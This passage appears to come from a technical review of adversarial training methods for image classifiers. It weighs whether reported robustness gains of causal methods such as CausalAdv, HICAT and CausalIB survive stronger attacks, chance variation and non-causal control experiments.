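A gain under PGD can also disappear completely under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests FTA2C, an add-on to adversarial training that is unrelated to the causal methods. On WRN-34-10, FTA2C raised accuracy from 51.58% to 52.70% under PGD-20 and from 49.83% to 51.07% under PGD-100. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 48.18% to 48.10%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The extra PGD steps didn't reveal the problem because they repeated the same kind of attack.

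CausalAdv's gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points on ResNet-18 were measured under PGD-20, with no AutoAttack test. Luo and colleagues tested HICAT more thoroughly, running PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and three AutoAttack components for up to 500 steps each. HICAT outperformed MART, UIAT and DHAT throughout.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack can also overstate a gain. MeanSparse, another add-on without a causal basis, changes the features inside an already robust network. The official RobustBench leaderboard lists 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack when MeanSparse is added to the leading CIFAR-10 network, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original network. On CIFAR-100, an adapted attack likewise turned an apparent gain of 2.1 points into a loss of 0.4, according to RobustBench's figures.

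These false gains are about as large as the real or apparent gains of CausalAdv and HICAT. But MeanSparse alters how the network processes each test image, and the attack had to approximate the gradient through that step. CausalAdv, DIAL, AIR, DHAT and HICAT change only the training loss, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with usable gradients. Against such networks, newer attacks have succeeded on few images where AutoAttack failed. On CIFAR-100, the MALT attack lowered the leading network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

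I would therefore expect

 most of their AutoAttack gains to survive an adapted attack, although nobody appears to have run one independently on any of the five. CausalDiff and CiiV process each test image in unusual ways, so their AutoAttack results carry the same risk as MeanSparse's.

### Chance differences

Even with a perfect attack, a small gain can be due to chance, partly because the test set is finite. Suppose two networks are tested under attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and on 10% of the images exactly one of them is right. The difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. AIR's gain of 0.08 points for DynACL and UIAT's gain of 0.23 are smaller than that standard error, while CausalAdv-T's gain of 1.63 is about five times as large.

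Results from smaller test sets are much less precise. CausalDiff's 83.01% was measured on 512 images, and the standard error of that figure alone is 1.7 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its robust accuracies were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This difference would matter if the baselines came from the leaderboard, but not if every method had the same test.

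Training the same network again with a different random seed also changes the result. On ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.18 points for CausalAdv-M and 0.16 for CausalAdv-T under PGD-20, but give none for the baselines. If TRADES varies as much as CausalAdv-T, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, so CausalAdv-T's 0.9-point lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to the seed. On MNIST, its lead is 0.17 points with a standard deviation of 0.10, which could easily be chance. The tables for DHAT and HICAT have no standard deviations.

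Automated tests can reduce some of this work, but they are too coarse to detect differences of a point or two. *Auto-ART* repeats its measurements with five seeds and compares a quick robustness score, RDI, with AutoAttack on ten networks. The rank correlation is 0.82, so the two measures order roughly four of the 45 possible pairs differently. The system also flagged 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking (also called gradient obfuscation), but with so few cases, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

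### Other norms and unforeseen attacks

Almost all the gains above were measured against the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. That robustness often doesn't carry over when an attacker changes the input in a different way. *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms, averaged over ten networks. The adversarially trained network in CausalDiff's comparison misclassified nearly every image attacked with StAdv.

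These results do not show that causal methods have a particular advantage against kinds of change not seen in training, although a network that relied on content should resist many of them. Zhang and colleagues tested CausalAdv only under ℓ∞ attacks. Ness and colleagues added ℓ2 attacks but reported no standard baseline for them. DIAL's leads under other norms were no larger than its leads on clean images.

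The ImageNet-UA benchmark was designed to test ImageNet classifiers against attacks outside the usual norms, such as fog or snow that an adversary places where it does the most harm. None of the gains in this section's tables were measured on it. HICAT would be the easiest method to test this way, since ImageNet networks have already been trained with and without its terms.

Luo and colleagues did test transferred attacks, which an attacker prepares on one network and uses on another. When the attacker prepared AutoAttack images on a VGG-16, a WRN-28-10 trained with HICAT classified 61.12% of them correctly, compared with 59.65% for UIAT and 60.39% for DHAT. These leads are smaller than in the white-box test. In the table of transfer results, the baseline SGLR is exactly 2.10 points ahead of MART in 16 of the 18 results for the first three pairs of networks, which is very unlikely for separate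 measurements.

### Corruptions and changes of style

Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate when the style of an image changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the most severe fog. Three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, the last being the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. Adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over all kinds of corruption, so a higher average doesn't rule out a large loss on one kind.

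Some networks trained without a causal term also classify corrupted images well. On the RobustBench leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks scores 88.23%, and a much smaller ResNet-18 trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several augmentations, scores 86.60%. Another ResNet-18, trained with Gaussian noise, scores 85.04%, but part of that result comes from test images with Gaussian noise, the same corruption used in training.

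The causal methods have a mixed record here. CausalDiff did well on traffic signs in fog, while AIR's gains on corruptions mostly followed its gains in clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues report only a transfer test for HICAT, in which HICAT led DHAT by 0.42 points on attacked images derived from ImageNet-C. CausalAdv's paper has no test on corruptions or changed styles.

DHAT and HICAT are supposed to handle changes in background, and this is straightforward to test. Running the pasted-background test of Moayeri and colleagues on HICAT, DHAT and UIAT networks with the same architecture would show whether subtracting background evidence makes a network less dependent on backgrounds, regardless of its effect on AutoAttack accuracy.

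## Whether the causal terms produce the gains

A loss term can raise robust accuracy for reasons unrelated to the causal argument behind it. Adding a second head, softening a target or penalising sensitivity to noise may help a network even if the change has nothing to do with style. Testing the causal argument therefore requires a control that keeps the extra term but removes its causal content.

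### What each method uses as style

| Method | What stands for style | Its role in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Part of the features orthogonal to the label layer | Independent of content, no arrow to the label |
| DHAT, HICAT | The image with the object masked out | No graph |
| ReLIC, AIR | Random augmentations | Independent of content, no arrow to the label |
| AdvBN | Means and variances of feature channels | No graph |
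| CausalIB | An unobserved confounder, handled with feature noise | Common cause of image and prediction |
| CiiV | An unobserved confounder, handled with masks | Common cause of image and prediction |
| Deep CAMA | Latent codes for manipulations and other causes | Causes of the image, independent of the label |
| CausalDiff | A latent code computed from the image | The loss penalises its dependence on the content code |

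The causal graphs in CausalAdv and CausalIB have different testable implications. An image's style alone should help predict its class if CausalIB's graph is right, but not if CausalAdv's is. No single variable can fit both graphs, though lighting may fit CausalAdv's and background may fit CausalIB's.

They also lead to different treatments. CausalAdv keeps the association between style and label and tries to make it the same under attack. Hua and colleagues want to cut the path from style to prediction. HICAT subtracts a background mainly when its score marks the background as misleading. Success with one of these treatments is weak evidence that the others work.

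In the CausalAdv paper, Zhang and colleagues object that CiiV depends on the strong assumption that confounding causes adversarial vulnerability, and that ReLIC overlooks the importance of style information. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* also assumes a confounder, but its candidates include excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations and frequency information, none of which is style in the everyday sense.

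### Removing the causal language

The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer concluded that one could essentially remove all the causal notions from Deep CAMA. Without them, the model is a variational autoencoder with separate latent codes. The meta-reviewer noted that the paper never used its graph for a true intervention or for counterfactual inference, which means inferring how a particular image would have differed if one of its causes had been different. The paper's calculations with interventions also gave the same results as ordinary conditioning.

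The two calculations can give different results. Suppose people mostly photograph cats in the evening and dogs at noon. Selecting the dim photographs raises the share of cats, but dimming every photograph leaves that share unchanged. In Deep CAMA's graph, nothing causes the manipulation, so the two calculations give the same result.

The meta-reviewer suggested a more familiar explanation for the robustness, which is that Bayesian methods average over many models. They also asked for comparisons with other variational autoencoders, but still found that the paper's merits outweighed these problems.

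The best reply to this criticism is that a causal graph can be a useful source of losses, which anyone can then test independently. CausalAdv is a good example, since its second head can be implemented without reference to causality. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't establish the causal explanation, because a head derived from a graph may work simply by supervising more of the features.

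### The control each method needs

| Method | Control | Closest reported test |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | A second head on all the features, without orthogonality | Linear and neural heads on the style part |
| HICAT | Random masks of the same size | Five ways of locating the object |
| AIR | A plain penalty on differences between augmented views | Its two factors penalised separately |
| CausalIB | An ordinary smoothness penalty | The penalty removed, or measured with another norm |

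Zhang and colleagues did not report a control for CausalAdv without orthogonality, in which a head would receive the full feature vector instead of the style part. In a ResNet-18, the full vector has only about ten more dimensions than the style part, so the two heads would receive almost the same input. If they gave the same robust accuracy, the independence of content and style would not explain the gains.

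Their results do allow a test of a different explanation, that the style terms merely repeat what TRADES does. If so, combining the two should add little. The table gives gains over the Madry loss in percentage points.

| Test | TRADES | Style terms | Both | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 1.72 | 2.52 | 2.63 | 4.24 |
| ResNet-18, CW-20 | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
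| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 2.88 | 1.98 | 4.51 | 4.86 |

The gains overlap heavily under PGD-20 but are nearly additive under the other two attacks, so the style terms seem to do something that TRADES does not. However, extra supervision from any second head could produce the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 experiments gave the style terms half as much weight in the combined loss, and it is uncertain which version of the loss produced the AutoAttack figures.

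**HICAT.** Luo and colleagues did not try random masks, but they compared five ways of making real ones. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

- Grad-CAM: 54.56%
- Grad-CAM++: 54.75%
- Integrated Gradients: 55.08%
- SOLO: 55.62%
- SAM: 56.10%

SOLO and SAM outline objects, while the other three methods map which pixels influence a network. Their ranking suggests that mask placement matters. Without a random-mask comparison, though, it is unclear how much of the 54.56% depends on finding the object.

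The background score shows a similar pattern. When Luo and colleagues varied the network used to estimate it, the correlation between estimated and measured scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose with it, from 54.05% to 54.68%. Four runs within 0.63 points are too few to settle whether better estimates improve accuracy. Shuffling the scores between images would test a correlation of about zero while keeping the average amount of subtraction the same.

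One explanation in the HICAT paper conflicts with how the method works. With the limit on inverse perturbations raised to 16/255, HICAT kept more than 52% accuracy under AutoAttack, while UIAT's accuracy fell to about 40.5%. The paper attributes this to the gate detecting the stronger background bias and subtracting more. But the gate receives only the natural image, and its network stays frozen during adversarial training, so its value for a given image is the same at every inverse limit. The subtraction could still increase if the background logits grow. It might also help just by softening overconfident targets. Dividing the target logits by a constant, with no mask, would test whether softening alone helps.

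Zhang, Weng and colleagues also added DHAT to two non-causal methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.90% to 53.69% with AWP, and from 51.85% to 54.05% with CFA, which adjusts adversarial training for each class. DHAT's terms therefore help on top of other improvements. But they combine a confident target with background subtraction, and separating the two effects would require a missing comparison, AWP or CFA with UIAT's uncorrected target.

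The baseline already includes a form of consistency, because ACL's contrastive loss compares attacked views of the same image. The control for AIR would add another plain penalty on differences between those views, with the same weight as AIR. In the nearest test, Xu and colleagues penalised AIR's two factors separately, which changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.15 points. Their lemma splits AIR into two such terms. Multiplying the factors is the step they took from the causal graph, and it appears to contribute almost nothing. The remaining comparisons between views may still be useful, but they can be made without the graph.

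**CausalIB.** The main ablations by Hua and colleagues do not include an ordinary smoothness penalty, but they do vary the norm that measures differences between the estimated effects. The causal argument has no bearing on this choice, because both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 norm are zero exactly when the estimates agree. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD-20 was 38.98% without the penalty, 45.62% with ℓ2 and 53.71% with ℓ1. More than half of the gain with ℓ1 therefore depends on the choice of norm, though one penalty may be stronger than the other at the same weight.

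Their comparison also includes randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image and combines the resulting predictions. On CIFAR-10 it reached 22.23% under PGD-20, compared with 35.89% for CausalIB, so adding noise is not enough by itself to explain the result. A closer control would keep the bottleneck and the feature noise but replace the causal penalty with

‖ f(z + r) − f(z) ‖²

This directly penalises changes in the output f when noise r is added to the features z. It does not estimate a causal effect.

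### Causal and non-causal alignment on the same network

Several papers use WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same perturbation limit. The next table compares CausalAdv-T with two alignment methods that have no causal graph. The last column gives the TRADES result from the same paper as each method's result.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | TRADES under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-T | 84.19 | 54.09 | 52.46 |
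| DIAL-KL | 85.25 | 53.75 | 53.08 |
| AR-AT | 90.89 | 50.77 | 51.75 |

CausalAdv-T is 0.3 points more robust than DIAL-KL and 1.1 points less accurate on clean images. The three TRADES results differ by 1.3 points, so a 0.3-point difference is weak evidence that the causal term is better than a domain classifier. The order also depends on the attack. Levi and colleagues found that removing the domain classifier from DIAL-KL lowered its accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.87 points, while CausalAdv-T's lead over TRADES under that attack is 0.67 points.

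HICAT compares more favorably with non-causal methods. In HICAT's main CIFAR-10 table, SGLR, which refines training labels using the network's own predictions, has almost the same clean accuracy (85.76% compared with 85.92%), but HICAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.5 points higher. However, HICAT also uses inverse adversarial examples, which SGLR doesn't, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of treating backgrounds separately.

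### Measuring dependence on style

If the causal explanation is right, a causal term should increase robustness by reducing a network's dependence on style. Researchers can test this dependence by predicting style from the features, or by swapping an image's style and checking whether the predicted class changes. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a network encodes lighting in one feature but gives that feature no weight in its decision, lighting is easy to predict from the features, but swapping it doesn't change the predicted class.

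A recent test of the first kind found that content and style were not completely separated. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) divides features into a content subspace and a style subspace, then tests them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An image's nearest neighbours tended to share its shape in the content subspace and its texture in the style subspace. But retrieval by texture was highly accurate in both subspaces, so the content features still contained style. The experiment did not involve attacks, but the same test would work on the two parts of CausalAdv's features.

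The evidence for HICAT is less direct, because Luo and colleagues show individual activation maps but do not measure how much they overlap with the background. On a picture of a snowplow, HICAT's confidence in the right class was 90.4%, compared with 70.4% for DHAT. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to HICAT keeping the helpful background. That may be sensible, but it means the network still relies on the background and is not invariant to it. A few chosen pictures also cannot establish how much the network depends on backgrounds in general.

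Levi and colleagues compared five randomly chosen features on natural and attacked images. The differences in mean and standard deviation were close to zero for DIAL and mostly larger for standard adversarial training. This comparison measures how much the features respond to an attack, and a network could show small differences while still depending heavily on texture or background.

Neither of the two earlier comparisons of a style measure with robustness clearly supports the causal explanation. Ness and colleagues found no significant correlation between the measure and accuracy under attack, and Hamscher and colleagues found that the networks that relied most on shape were the least robust to FGSM.

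*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compares training losses more closely by looking for smooth local deformations that affect one group of networks more than another. The networks were CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s trained normally, with PGD, with TRADES or with MART. The PGD and TRADES networks differed less from each other than robust networks did from ordinary ones. These deformations are not style in any of the senses above, and each robust group had only five networks, but the same method could test whether CausalAdv-T changes what a TRADES network is sensitive to.

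Researchers still dispute the standard tests of style dependence. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges a well-known conclusion drawn from images with conflicting shape and texture, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines whether such images are a reliable test. Using several tests, including swapped backgrounds and changed lighting, would be safer.

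An experiment could settle whether the causal terms produce CausalAdv's gains by training networks with different weights on the style terms, along with control networks that have a second head but no orthogonality. It would measure each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the share of its predictions that change when the style is swapped. If the causal terms produce the gains, robustness should rise as that share falls, and the controls should improve less on both measures. If the controls become just as robust while their predictions change as often as before, the extra head is the better explanation.
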